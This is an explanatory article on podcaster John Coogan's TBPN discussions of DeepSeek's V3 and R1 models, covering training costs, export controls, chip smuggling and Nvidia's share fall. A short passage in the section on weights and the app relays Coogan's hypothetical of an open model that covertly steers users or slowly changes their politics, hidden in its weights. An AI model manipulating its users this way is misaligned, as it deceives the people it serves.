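# John Coogan on DeepSeek and the US–China AI race

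## John Coogan, TBPN and the DeepSeek models

John Coogan is an American technology entrepreneur who has also made video essays about the industry. He and Jordi Hays host TBPN, a daily live show on technology and business. In January 2025, when the show was still called Technology Brothers, they devoted two long episodes to DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company whose cheap and freely downloadable models had shaken American confidence that the US was safely ahead of China. Coogan has kept returning to the subject since then, most recently in a July 2026 essay on Kimi K3, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot.

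### The show and its owner

TBPN stands for Technology Business Programming Network. The show airs on X and YouTube from 11 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pacific time each weekday, and TBPN lists Mark Zuckerberg, Sam Altman and Satya Nadella among its past guests. Between interviews, the hosts read articles and posts aloud and argue about them. Much of what Coogan says on air is therefore someone else's writing, with his own remarks added mid-paragraph, which makes the show easy to misquote.

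The audience is small by broadcast standards. Net Influencer counted 58,000 YouTube subscribers when the show was sold, and The AI Report's *OpenAI Acquires Tech Talk Show TBPN in First Media Company Purchase* cites a Wired figure of around 70,000 viewers an episode. Advertisers paid about $5 million to reach them in 2025 and were expected to pay more than $30 million in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal. Sponsors included the fintech companies Ramp and Plaid, as well as Google, which advertised Gemini, its competitor to OpenAI's ChatGPT.

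OpenAI bought TBPN on 2 April 2026 and announced the deal in a message to staff from Fidji Simo, its CEO of applications (OpenAI, 2026). Under the agreement, TBPN still chooses its guests, runs its programming and makes its own editorial decisions. It also sits inside OpenAI's Strategy organisation and reports to Chris Lehane, and Simo wrote that she wanted to use the team's marketing talent outside the show. The Decoder's *OpenAI decides the best way to fight critical AI coverage* reported that the advertising business was to close, which leaves OpenAI funding the show. Fortune (2026) gave the price as the "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, a figure from the Financial Times. Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026) reported that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had posted that he did not expect the hosts to go any easier on the company.

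Ownership matters here because DeepSeek and Moonshot give away models that compete with what OpenAI sells. OpenAI has a financial interest in whether those models are any good, whether their makers copied American work, whether American companies should use them and whether China should get more Nvidia chips. AiNews reported that critics saw a conflict of interest, particularly in coverage of competitors. A commentary in Fortune (2026) called the concern valid, though it placed the deeper significance of the deal elsewhere. The editorial terms settle who picks the guests, but they do not remove the financial interest. The concern does not apply to the two DeepSeek programmes of January 2025, which Coogan and Hays made more than fourteen months before the sale, but it is relevant to the Kimi K3 essay.

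### From a hedge fund to R1

DeepSeek's money and first chips came from High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that trades by algorithm. Liang Wenfeng, who now also runs DeepSeek, founded the fund in 2015, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. By mid-2022 High-Flyer owned more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the best on sale, and had spent about $180 million on two data centres. The only other companies in China with that many A100s were four large technology firms. High-Flyer set up DeepSeek as a separate company in 2023 and funded it itself. Outside investors had shown little interest in a lab without a business model, according to Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis from the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis.

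DeepSeek makes large language models. Each consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Running the finished model to get answers is called inference. A lab pays for training once but for inference with every question, so a model can be cheap to train and expensive to run, or the reverse. DeepSeek's models are open-weight, meaning that the company publishes the weights and anyone can download them, run them on their own machines and alter them. People who use DeepSeek's own app, however, send their questions to the company's computers. Open-weight is a weaker standard than open source. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) points out that R1 came with a permissive licence and an unusually full account of the training, but without the training data.

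**V2** came out in May 2024 and drew little notice outside the field, though SemiAnalysis wrote about it right away. Coogan read that article aloud on TBPN eight months later. V2 used two ideas that DeepSeek has built on since. One is a mixture of experts, in which a router sends each token (a word or piece of a word) to a few of the model's many small sub-networks, called experts, so most of the model is idle at any moment. V2 had more than 160 experts and used six at a time.

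The other idea, multi-head latent attention, saves memory. As a model generates text, it stores two sets of numbers, keys and values, for every token so far, and this cache grows with the conversation. DeepSeek's method uses a matrix to compress each token's internal vector into a much shorter one, which it stores with a small record of the token's position. Other matrices rebuild the keys and values from the short vector when the model needs them. Patel and colleagues estimated that this shrinks the cache by about 93 percent, so each query needs less hardware. In the article Coogan read out, SemiAnalysis estimated that an eight-chip server running at full capacity could bring in $50 an hour at DeepSeek's prices and cost about $15.

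The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (December 2024) describes a model with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are used for each token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens and did much of the arithmetic in an 8-bit number format, which is faster and takes less memory. In the company's own tests, V3 performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was then seven months old.

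On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The computing power used for these steps is called test-time compute, and more of it often gives a better answer. OpenAI had shown the first well-known reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without disclosing how it worked, whereas DeepSeek published its method.

The recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) starts from the V3 base model and a supply of problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and code. For each problem the model writes 16 attempts. A simple program scores them, for instance by comparing the final number with the known solution or by running the code against tests. Each attempt then gets an advantage, its score *r* measured against the rest of its group:

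A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, and the others score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. Over 10,400 such steps, without anyone showing the model how to reason, its accuracy on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its answers also grew much longer as it began to check and revise its work.

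DeepSeek called that first model R1-Zero. Its output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese, so the company trained R1 itself in several further stages, with written examples and a reward for sticking to one language. The description "comparable to o1" was fair for mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME against 79.2 for o1. It was a little generous elsewhere, since R1 trailed on graduate-level science questions (71.5 to 75.7) and on one of the programming tests (53.3 to 61.7).

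The company also used R1 to train smaller models. It collected about 800,000 worked answers and used them to train six models based on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, the smallest with 1.5 billion parameters. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. American labs routinely do this with their own models, but distilling a competitor's model is disputed. On 29 January 2025, after both TBPN programmes had aired, OpenAI told the New York Times that it was reviewing signs that DeepSeek had "inappropriately distilled" its models.

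CSIS considers the evidence for that quite strong, chiefly because early DeepSeek models often answered that they were ChatGPT when users asked what they were. The models could also have picked up that answer from the web, which is full of text that ChatGPT wrote. DeepSeek's researchers later told the referees of the journal Nature that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, though its base model had been trained on whatever AI-written text was already online. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* quotes one of those referees, Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, who could not rule out copying but thought replications by other labs showed that the method works without it. This answers the charge fairly well for R1's reasoning, but it is much weaker evidence about what went into V3.

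### The $5.6 million figure

The number that made DeepSeek famous comes from a small table in the V3 report. Coogan joked about it in the first minute of his first programme on the company. A GPU hour is one chip running for one hour, and the H800 is an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU hours | At $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
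| Extending the length of text it can handle | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Each trillion tokens took 180,000 GPU hours, or 3.7 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips. At that rate, 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million GPU hours, the figure in the first line. The $2 is an assumed rental price per GPU hour. DeepSeek mostly runs its own data centres, so the dollar total estimates what renting the chips would cost, not what DeepSeek paid.

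DeepSeek stated plainly that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, failed attempts, the purchase of the chips, and the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning during post-training. CSIS and Patel and colleagues describe the figure as pre-training alone, which is slightly too narrow. It also includes two other stages, which add less than 5 percent.

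*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies general formulas for training compute to a model of V3's design and estimates about 2.5 million GPU hours, close to the reported 2.8 million. Anyone can confirm the model's size from the published weights, but the amount of training text is known only from DeepSeek's own report. The reported hours are consistent with both figures, so there is no need to suppose a hidden run many times larger.

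Comparisons with American models depend on which model is chosen. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training run took eleven times as many GPU hours (30.84 million), on the better H100 chip, for comparable or worse results. Patel and colleagues put the cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the tens of millions of dollars, which would make DeepSeek's run several times cheaper, far short of the fiftyfold difference that some claimed between V3 and its peers.

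R1's own cost was unknown until September 2025, when Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the peer-reviewed version of the paper in Nature. At the same assumed rate of $2 an hour, it came to $294,000: $202,000 for R1-Zero, $10,000 for creating training examples and $82,000 for R1 itself. Because R1 was built on V3, V3's cost has to be added, which brings the total to about $5.9 million. That total again leaves out preparatory work, including experiments on a smaller model. In January 2025 Patel and colleagues had taken DeepSeek's silence about R1's computing power as a sign that it was hiding how many chips it had. If the published figure is right, 512 chips were enough for the main training runs, and that particular suspicion was misplaced.

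They estimated that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with servers worth about $1.6 billion and $944 million in operating costs. The two companies share these machines for trading, research, training and inference, and V3's training run would have occupied about 4 percent of them. The estimate relies on anonymous industry sources, and the other accounts that include it, such as the CSIS paper, mostly repeat it without confirming it. Even if the true figure were half as large, DeepSeek would be a well-equipped lab that had trained one model very economically, rather than a newcomer that had matched OpenAI on a very small budget.

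### The chip rules in January 2025

DeepSeek could build up such a stock partly because the first American export controls on chips for China had a gap. In October 2022 the US government restricted chips that exceeded two thresholds, one for processing power and one for the speed of the links between chips. This ruled out Nvidia's A100 and the forthcoming H100. Nvidia slowed the links, kept the processing power the same, and sold the modified chips as the A800 and H800. CSIS notes that these were close enough to the originals that Chinese buyers had almost no reason to smuggle. Washington banned both in October 2023, but Nvidia could still sell the H20, which has far less processing power than the H100 but more memory bandwidth, making it well suited to inference. H100s were never legal to sell in China, so if DeepSeek did have 10,000 of them there, someone broke the export rules. On 13 January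 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department published the AI diffusion rule, which extended the controls to most of the world. It barred sales to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, capped them for about 120 countries and exempted 18 allies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* adds that the rule also covered the weights of certain advanced closed models, though not open ones, and gave exporters at least 120 days to comply. Exporters never had to comply, because the bureau later announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officers not to enforce the requirements due on 15 May 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence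 Diffusion as Biden Exits*.

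## 24 January 2025: the first programme on DeepSeek

Coogan and Hays made their first programme on DeepSeek on Friday 24 January 2025, four days after R1 came out. They don't give the date on air, but they wish the audience a good weekend, announce their first live show for Monday, and treat President Trump's executive order on cryptocurrency as fresh news. On TBPN the following Monday, when Nvidia's shares were already falling, Hays recalled that they had discussed backdoors for chips on "Friday".

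### Subsidy and cheap inference

In the first few minutes of TBPN's Friday programme, Hays said he thought China was repeating what it had done with TikTok and the drone maker DJI, which was to sell a product in America for far less than it costs, wait until companies and consumers depend on it, and collect their data. He assumed that the Chinese state stands behind every important Chinese company, whether the company likes it or not. He was joking when he said the show's mission was to "take down CCP fronts" (Chinese Communist Party), but his suspicion was real and he returned to it throughout the hour. He based it on the pattern set by other companies and had no evidence specific to DeepSeek.

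Coogan accepted much of this. He read out a long post by an AI commentator on X, who argued that costs in China are hard to trace because regional governments absorb so many of them. Early Bitcoin miners there got free electricity from power plants that had no other customers. Local governments paid to build Alibaba's warehouses, so the company appeared to have few assets when it went public. Hays concluded that DeepSeek might truthfully say it had spent $5 million while a local government spent $5 billion, and Coogan agreed. He added that, while working at a venture capital firm that invested in emerging markets, he had read leaked American diplomatic cables about doing business in Kenya. They gave him the impression that American companies bid there on their own while their Chinese rivals had the whole government behind them.

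Coogan and Hays disagreed about how much a subsidy could explain. Hays read out a post by Neil Khosla, whose father, Hays noted, has a large stake in OpenAI. Khosla called DeepSeek economic warfare and said the company was faking a low cost to justify a low price, so that everyone would switch and American AI would stop making money. Hays said this was true. Coogan thought DeepSeek probably was hiding costs, but he rejected the rest because anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines, whatever DeepSeek charges. "It's cheaper to inference," he said, and that benefited even people who never paid DeepSeek.

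His best evidence was the SemiAnalysis article of May 2024 on the earlier V2 model. DeepSeek claimed that one server with eight H800 chips could generate 50,000 tokens a second, or 180 million an hour. At DeepSeek's price of $0.28 per million tokens, that would bring in about $50 an hour. The server costs $15 an hour, which leaves $35, a gross margin of 70 percent.

The same numbers allow a rough test of Hays's theory. At full load, hidden subsidies would have to cover more than two-thirds of the server's true cost before DeepSeek lost money on each token. No server runs at full load around the clock, but this one would break even at 30 percent of its peak. However, the test relies on DeepSeek's own figure for speed and uses V2 rather than R1, the model under debate. R1 writes far more tokens per question, and DeepSeek sold access to it at about 4 percent of OpenAI's price for o1. *DeepSeek's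 Lesson* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, mentions analysts who suspected that R1's margins were thin.

DeepSeek's low training cost could also be explained without a secret subsidy. The following week, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed that the cost of training a model of given quality was falling about fourfold a year. He also judged V3 to be worse than the best American models of a year earlier, by enough to halve the expected cost again. On those assumptions, a model like V3 should cost about an eighth as much to train as those American models had, and DeepSeek's reported figure was no better than that. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and had reason to play down its achievement. CSIS rejected the stronger claim, then circulating, that the results were fabricated propaganda, because researchers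 at American universities had already reproduced some of them.

Hays gave a better reply on Monday, saying that the model was very cheap on DeepSeek's own servers but much more expensive anywhere else. Coogan then read out a post complaining that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to whichever company hosts a model, was choosing the Chinese host by default because it cost least. So developers could run R1 elsewhere, but many used the servers Hays was worried about because they were cheaper. Coogan's point about efficiency is sound, but his claim that DeepSeek's own price did not matter is weaker.

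### The weights and the app

Hays wanted Americans to treat DeepSeek as they should have treated TikTok. Coogan thought the comparison confused running DeepSeek's model with using its service. Downloading the weights and running them on a server rented from Amazon or Google sends nothing back to China and does nothing to improve DeepSeek's next model, but DeepSeek receives every question that people type into its app or pay to send to its servers. When Hays read out a post by a developer who had sent DeepSeek 200,000 requests in a few hours for about 50 cents, Coogan said this was the kind of use to worry about, because DeepSeek could train on each request. He compared DeepSeek with Meta, whose Llama models are also free to download, and argued that Meta's advantage comes from the huge number of people who use Llama inside Instagram, whose reactions it can collect. He said it "would be very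 bad" if Americans started using DeepSeek's app in place of Google.

Hays answered that China would never let OpenAI gain such a foothold and that America should follow its example. Coogan pointed out that anyone could carry Llama into China on a hard drive. Hays then cited Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iran's nuclear programme after spreading through computers in many countries, to argue that software can do harm without contacting its maker. Coogan replied that the code needed to run a language model is short, relies mostly on well-known public libraries, and is easy to check.

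That answers the worry about spyware but not the question of how the model might behave, which Coogan raised a little later. He imagined a reliable, very cheap open model that never contacts its maker but slowly starts steering its users as they ask it questions. He called it a great science fiction plot, or possibly an actual problem. He did not think current models were intelligent enough for anyone to hide such behaviour in them, "but maybe in the future". On Monday he returned to the idea, wondering about a model that very slowly changed people's political philosophy.

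Checking the code would not reveal this, because the behaviour would be stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line. A user would have to test the model with many different prompts, and could still miss a gradual change.

Ordinary censorship also blurs his distinction. On Friday he read out the claim that only DeepSeek's website refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings, and that the model itself would discuss them. By Monday Hays had seen the model running in Perplexity, an American search service, where it acknowledged the events but heavily played them down. One informal trial is weak evidence, but it suggests that some of the slant is in the model's weights.

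### "Flipped around"

Coogan said he had been among those who opposed American companies publishing their most advanced models, because they saw this as "giving our best tech to the CCP for free". With DeepSeek's release, he said, the situation had "flipped around", and a Chinese company was giving its best model to the Americans.

He did not say what he now thought American labs should do. His reversal undoes only part of his old argument. If a Chinese lab can build and publish a model as good as o1, keeping American models of that standard closed no longer denies China anything, but the argument still holds for whatever American labs can do that Chinese labs cannot. Heim and Huang, two policy researchers writing in the newsletter ChinaTalk, noted that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best work private, so outsiders cannot tell from published models how much more American labs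 can do.

Coogan suggested two motives for DeepSeek to give the model away. One was commercial pressure. With Llama, Mark Zuckerberg had already made it hard for smaller labs to charge for anything slightly worse than the best, and DeepSeek was doing the same with a model much closer to the best. The other was pride, and Coogan wondered whether it mattered more. He described the release as "a middle finger" to the export controls and a way of announcing that China had caught up. Heim and Huang also thought that DeepSeek had released the model on the day of Trump's inauguration to shake American confidence, since test results for a preview of R1 had been public since November. In an interview that Hays read out, Liang Wenfeng said that publishing is more a cultural act than a commercial one and helps to attract talented people. Hays did not believe any of this. Coogan was less dismissive,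 but on Monday he wondered whether DeepSeek would keep its next model to itself once it had an advantage worth protecting.

### GPT-4's outputs

Coogan believed that part of what DeepSeek was giving away had come from OpenAI. The commentator whose post he read out had written that DeepSeek was not copying or cheating, but at most reverse engineering. Hays objected that China is notorious for industrial espionage. Coogan thought DeepSeek had not simply copied an American model, because its published design had real differences, but that much of its training data was text it had extracted from GPT-4 through OpenAI's paid service. He joked that OpenAI must have been pleased with its mysterious billion-dollar customer, then suggested more seriously that this might be the real hidden cost of the model. He said that another firm could have gathered the text and passed it on, and that DeepSeek would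 never admit to having spent $100 million on OpenAI credits.

On Monday he explained why such data would be valuable. Text from the open web is full of junk that a lab has to clean out. Text from GPT-4 is in effect already clean, so a model that learns from it has a head start. He also drew the comforting conclusion that if DeepSeek had taken two years to collect GPT-4's outputs, copying GPT-5 might take another two, with tighter limits on chips by then.

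Coogan offered no evidence for any of this, and the evidence since then supports only part of it. The models that identified themselves as ChatGPT had certainly been trained on text from ChatGPT, but that text could have come from the web, so this does not show that DeepSeek bought outputs from OpenAI on a large scale, let alone for $100 million. The charge is even weaker for R1's reasoning, which was what had caused the excitement. Amodei had strong commercial reasons to press the accusation but declined to take a position on it.

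### Could anyone hide a million chips?

The programme's longest argument was about how DeepSeek got its hardware. Both hosts had heard Alexandr Wang, the head of the data company Scale AI, say DeepSeek had around 50,000 Nvidia chips, and Coogan assumed DeepSeek was hiding the true number because of the export controls. Hays compared Nvidia to Toyota, whose Hilux trucks keep turning up in the hands of terrorists. He said that at a certain volume, the manufacturer could find out how they got there. He wanted someone to press Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, for an explanation.

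Coogan's account of the loopholes was muddled. He said that a buyer could officially get 50,000 chips over four years, and could get round that limit by setting up shell companies that each ordered fewer than 1,600. Caps like these came from the AI diffusion rule, which applied them to other countries and barred sales to China altogether. The Commerce Department had published the rule only eleven days before the programme, so it could not explain chips that DeepSeek already had.

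Coogan's argument about the future was stronger. Meta and Elon Musk's company xAI were each building clusters of 100,000 chips, and he estimated that each cluster would cost about $5 billion and draw 150 megawatts. If the next generation of models needed a million chips, he argued, smugglers could not hide them, because satellites would detect the data centres and the orders would appear in Nvidia's accounts. He said only about four companies in America could plausibly have placed orders that large.

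Hays thought this naive. He said governments had never managed to stop the trade in arms or drugs, and American agents could know exactly who ran a cartel and still take decades to bring him down. He added that nothing prevented a company in Argentina from ordering 1,000 chips and passing them on. Coogan answered that the smugglers would have to do that 10,000 times. (For a million chips it would be 1,000 times, which is still a lot.) He also pointed out the main difference from the drug trade, which is that nearly all the chips come from one listed American company that the government can pressure directly.

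Coogan and Hays were partly talking about different numbers of chips. At the $24,000 per H100 that Coogan quoted, 50,000 chips cost $1.2 billion and a million cost $24 billion. The following week, Amodei wrote that $1 billion of trade can be hidden but $10 billion hardly can, and that a million chips might be hard to smuggle physically. On that view, Hays was right about the chips DeepSeek might already have, and Coogan was right about the chips it would need later.

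On Monday Coogan read out a post saying that Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's billings in the latest quarter, apparently about $7.7 billion in the three months to 27 October 2024. He said Singapore could not be using that many chips. He had been sceptical about a backdoor, but he now said Hays had been completely right.

He conceded more than the figure warranted, because billings record where Nvidia sends the invoice. The same post noted that, according to Nvidia, shipments to Singapore itself were insignificant, so nearly all the chips went to places the figure does not identify. A smuggler might buy through a Singapore company, and so might an international firm buying there for data centres in other countries. If the whole $7.7 billion had gone on diverted H100s, it would have bought around 320,000 in a single quarter, more than six times the stock that anyone attributed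 to DeepSeek. Some of the chips may well have reached China, but the billings cannot show how many. If a large diversion was hidden in the billings, Coogan's original argument was half right, because the anomaly had turned up in Nvidia's accounts, where he said it would.

There is also evidence that DeepSeek did not need smuggled chips to train V3. CSIS cites the technology analyst Ben Thompson, who observed that many of DeepSeek's engineering tricks make most sense on chips with slow links between them, and Nvidia had slowed those links to make the H800 legal. This does not show what other chips DeepSeek owned. Coogan admitted on Monday that complaining about the chips was partly a way of coping with bad news, but he thought the question still mattered because evidence of evasion would be a reason to rewrite the rules or enforce them better.

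### "The last great model"

Near the end of Friday's discussion, Coogan asked whether R1 might be an aberration, "the last great model that China can build" before export controls seriously constrained it, or whether Chinese labs would find a way to match what xAI and Meta were building. Hays had no doubt that they would. Over the next two weeks, specialists took up much the same question and disagreed about whether DeepSeek had shown that the controls had failed.

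Amodei argued that the export controls were never meant to keep a few tens of thousands of chips out of China, and that the reported make-up of DeepSeek's stock showed them working: H800s that it had probably bought before the ban, H20s that were still legal, and some H100s that were very likely smuggled. Without controls, he argued, all of the chips would have been H100s. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. He thought China would have such AI too only if it could get that many.

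Heim and Huang reached a similar view based on the timing of the restrictions. Serious restrictions had begun only in October 2023, so Chinese companies were still using data centres they had equipped earlier. They quoted Liang, who said that DeepSeek's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips". He estimated that Chinese labs needed four times the computing power to get the same result, with half of that gap coming from less efficient training and half from less efficient use of data. Heim and Huang added that AI companies typically use 60 to 80 percent of their computing power to serve users and the rest for development. A shortage might therefore leave a Chinese lab able to train another excellent model but unable to offer it to many people.

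*DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025), from the Washington think tank Brookings, took the opposite side. It argued that the controls were speeding up the progress they were supposed to slow, because they forced engineers in China to economise, which engineers with unlimited chips have little reason to do. Once China could make its own advanced chips, it would have both the hardware and the better methods. The paper also pointed to an active black market in chips and to Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries over the internet.

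Heim and Ashley Lin responded to the argument from scarcity in a RAND commentary, which is not an independent second opinion because Heim co-wrote it. They argued that if having fewer chips really led to better innovation, poorly equipped startups would be leading the field. This is a little unfair to Brookings, which claimed only that scarcity makes people frugal. Thompson's observation about the slow links suggests that it did in DeepSeek's case. A stronger objection is that DeepSeek published its methods, so American labs could apply the same savings to far larger clusters, and frugality alone would not close the gap.

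The case for export controls depended heavily on fixing failures that RAND itself listed. Washington realised within about a month that the H800 got round its rules, but took a year to ban it. TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, had produced hundreds of thousands of controlled chip components for Huawei. China could still buy the H20, and reasoning models had made chips of that kind more valuable. The export wall Coogan had in mind did not yet exist in January 2025. Heim and Huang expected the real test of the controls to come when Chinese companies had to expand or replace the data centres they had built before the rules tightened, especially if the next generation of models needed 100,000 chips to train.

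## 27 January 2025: the fall in Nvidia's shares

Nvidia's shares were down about 15 percent when Coogan and Hays recorded their second programme on DeepSeek on Monday 27 January 2025. Coogan called it a disaster. Hays joked that they had been buying all morning through one of the show's sponsors, and predicted that Wall Street would recover once it learned about the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource raises its total consumption. By the close the shares had fallen 17 percent and Nvidia had lost $589 billion in market value, according to a Bloomberg story in The Edge Singapore. That was more than twice the previous record for a one-day loss on the US stock market, about $279 billion in September 2024.

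The selling went well beyond Nvidia. McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported mid-afternoon falls of more than 19 percent at the chip company Broadcom and about 15 percent at Oracle. Vistra, a power company whose shares had soared on hopes that it would sell electricity to data centres, lost more than a quarter of its value.

The timing is a little odd, because DeepSeek had published V3 and its training cost in December, and R1 had been out for a week. Coogan read out a joke by the investor Martin Shkreli that Wall Street had needed a month to read one tweet about V3. Over the weekend, though, many more people saw an essay by Jeffrey Emanuel, a blogger and former hedge-fund analyst, who argued for betting against Nvidia. Slashdot's *One Blogger Helped Spark NVIDIA's $600B Stock Collapse*, which summarises a MarketWatch article, puts the essay's readership at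 35 the day after he posted it. Two well-known investors, with more than four million followers between them, then shared it. Nobody can say how many shareholders sold because of it. Understanding AI's *I don’t believe DeepSeek crashed Nvidia’s stock* rejects the usual view that DeepSeek caused the fall.

### Emanuel's case against Nvidia

Coogan built the first part of Monday's programme around this essay. He read partly from the original and partly from a summary that matches Willison's (2025) in *The impact of competition and DeepSeek on Nvidia* almost word for word. The argument is therefore Emanuel's, with comments added by Coogan.

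Emanuel attributed Nvidia's dominance to four advantages. Its drivers, the software a computer uses to control the chip, work reliably on Linux. Its programming system, CUDA, is the one AI engineers learn. Its interconnect, which it gained by buying the Israeli company Mellanox, lets thousands of chips train one model together. Nvidia can also put its enormous profits back into research.

He thought all four were in danger. Programming tools such as Triton and JAX let engineers write code once and run it on several makers' chips, and language models were getting better at translating CUDA code. Cerebras, a startup, was making a giant chip from a whole silicon wafer, which reduces the need to link many small ones. Nvidia's margins of 75 to 90 percent gave other companies a reason to compete with it, especially its largest customers. Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, Google and Apple were designing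 their own chips.

Coogan was sceptical about the drivers for chips from AMD, Nvidia's main rival. He said the programmer George Hotz had tried to move AI code to AMD's chips and had given up because the drivers had so many bugs. AMD's chief executive promised to fix them, but a year later developers were making the same complaint. On paper AMD's chips cost about half as much for the same computing power, but Coogan thought a well-funded AI team would be very reluctant to spend its time on another company's bugs.

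According to the summary, DeepSeek's V3 was about 45 times more efficient to train than its competitors, and R1 was 27 times cheaper to use than o1. Hays read out Emanuel's conclusion that, naively, the industry's need for computing power should be divided by 25 or 30. The training figure is too high as a general comparison, since Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took only about eleven times as many GPU hours to train as V3. Coogan added that companies had paid whatever Nvidia asked while they were racing to be first with a model as good as GPT-4. He said customers would start comparing prices if engineers could simplify such a model until it ran well on AMD's chips.

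He also pointed out that someone can doubt Nvidia without doubting AI, a distinction that much of that day's commentary missed. Emanuel expected AI to transform the economy but questioned why one company should keep most of the profit. He noted that the various descendants of the Wright brothers' company were together worth no more than $10 billion. Customers' own chips threaten Nvidia's share of spending on AI hardware, whereas DeepSeek's efficiency threatened total spending. Most of Emanuel's essay is about Nvidia's share, but the fall in power companies' stock prices suggests that investors were worried about the total, because Vistra sells the same electricity whether a data centre runs on Nvidia's chips or Google's.

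### The two scaling laws

Whether the total would shrink depended on how labs would improve their models. Coogan, still following Emanuel, described two scaling laws that researchers have observed. The older one concerns pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of text. Performance improves as a lab increases the amount of text, the number of parameters and the computing power. Coogan credited this scaling with the leap from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

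By early 2025 the labs were running short of text. Frontier models trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens. Google has scanned about 40 million books, which at 65,000 to 130,000 tokens each would supply 2.6 to 5.2 trillion tokens, but the labs had probably used much of that text already. Coogan imagined spending ten times as much on a training run and getting a model only 2 percent better. Late in the programme he still called it "the big question" whether the old scaling law held.

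The newer law is that a finished model's answers tend to improve with more test-time compute, which it uses to write more intermediate steps. Coogan thought most people in technology were only just learning about this, and that it changed the economics of the whole industry. Labs used to spend nearly all the money before a model had any users, but they have to pay for test-time compute again with every question. GPT-4o answered a long prompt in seconds for a few cents, while o1 pro, the version of o1 in OpenAI's $200-a-month plan, could take five minutes on the same prompt. OpenAI had spent about $3,000 a task running its unreleased o3 model on ARC, a test made of difficult puzzles.

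This could easily cancel out a fall in price. Suppose an ordinary model answers a question in 300 tokens, and a reasoning model writes 8,000 tokens of working before the same 300-token answer. The second model generates almost 28 times as many tokens, so its answer would cost about the same even if the price per token were 27 times lower.

Nvidia made a similar case that afternoon. According to Slashdot's *Nvidia Dismisses China AI Threat, Says DeepSeek Still Needs Its Chips* (2025), the company called R1 "a perfect example of Test Time Scaling" and said the older kinds of scaling would continue alongside it. Nvidia had an interest in saying so, but Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher quoted in *DeepSeek Lemon, It's Wednesday*, also argued that better algorithms and more computing power complement each other, because better algorithms get more out of the same computing power and adding more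 still improves the results.

Coogan saw a complication for Nvidia in particular. Training a model requires thousands of closely linked chips, but answering questions doesn't, so Nvidia's interconnect matters less for that work. Google's own chip, the TPU, might suit it better, but he thought it was too early to say because model designs were still changing every year.

### A 5,000-word summary

Coogan had compared R1 with o1 pro the night before and was unimpressed by R1. He asked each for a 5,000-word account of Ross Ulbricht, who ran the online drug market Silk Road. By his account, o1 pro planned a word count for each part, kept a running total and reported at the end that it had written 5,400 words. R1 "thought a bunch" but produced only about a thousand, and Coogan said it had "failed my eval."

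One prompt shows very little. This one tests whether a model follows an instruction about length, and Coogan didn't say which account was more accurate or better written. The same model can also give different answers to the same prompt. He was comparing a free model with one from OpenAI's most expensive plan, whereas DeepSeek had claimed to match ordinary o1, mainly in mathematics and code, so a short essay about Silk Road doesn't contradict its claim. Coogan said he got reliably better results from o1 pro on other prompts too, but he described only this one in detail, and he admitted that he might be biased and "didn't test a bunch of stuff".

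Coogan suspected that many people were excited about R1 because it was the first reasoning model they had used, as they had never paid for o1. He compared them to someone whose first electric car is a Rivian and who marvels at the acceleration, years after Tesla's customers got used to it. He also doubted that most users could tell the two models apart on everyday questions. If they couldn't, the competition would depend mainly on price and on which app people already had on their phones, and R1's weaker result on his own test would hardly matter.

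### "One to many"

Coogan's test rested on a larger claim, that R1 was not much of an invention. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's distinction between going from "zero to one", or making something new, and going from "one to many", or making more of it more cheaply. He said America was good at the first and China at the second. He compared DeepSeek to a factory that uses a machine to make a shoe that one American makes by hand. He considered this a kind of innovation, but saw no new breakthroughs in it.

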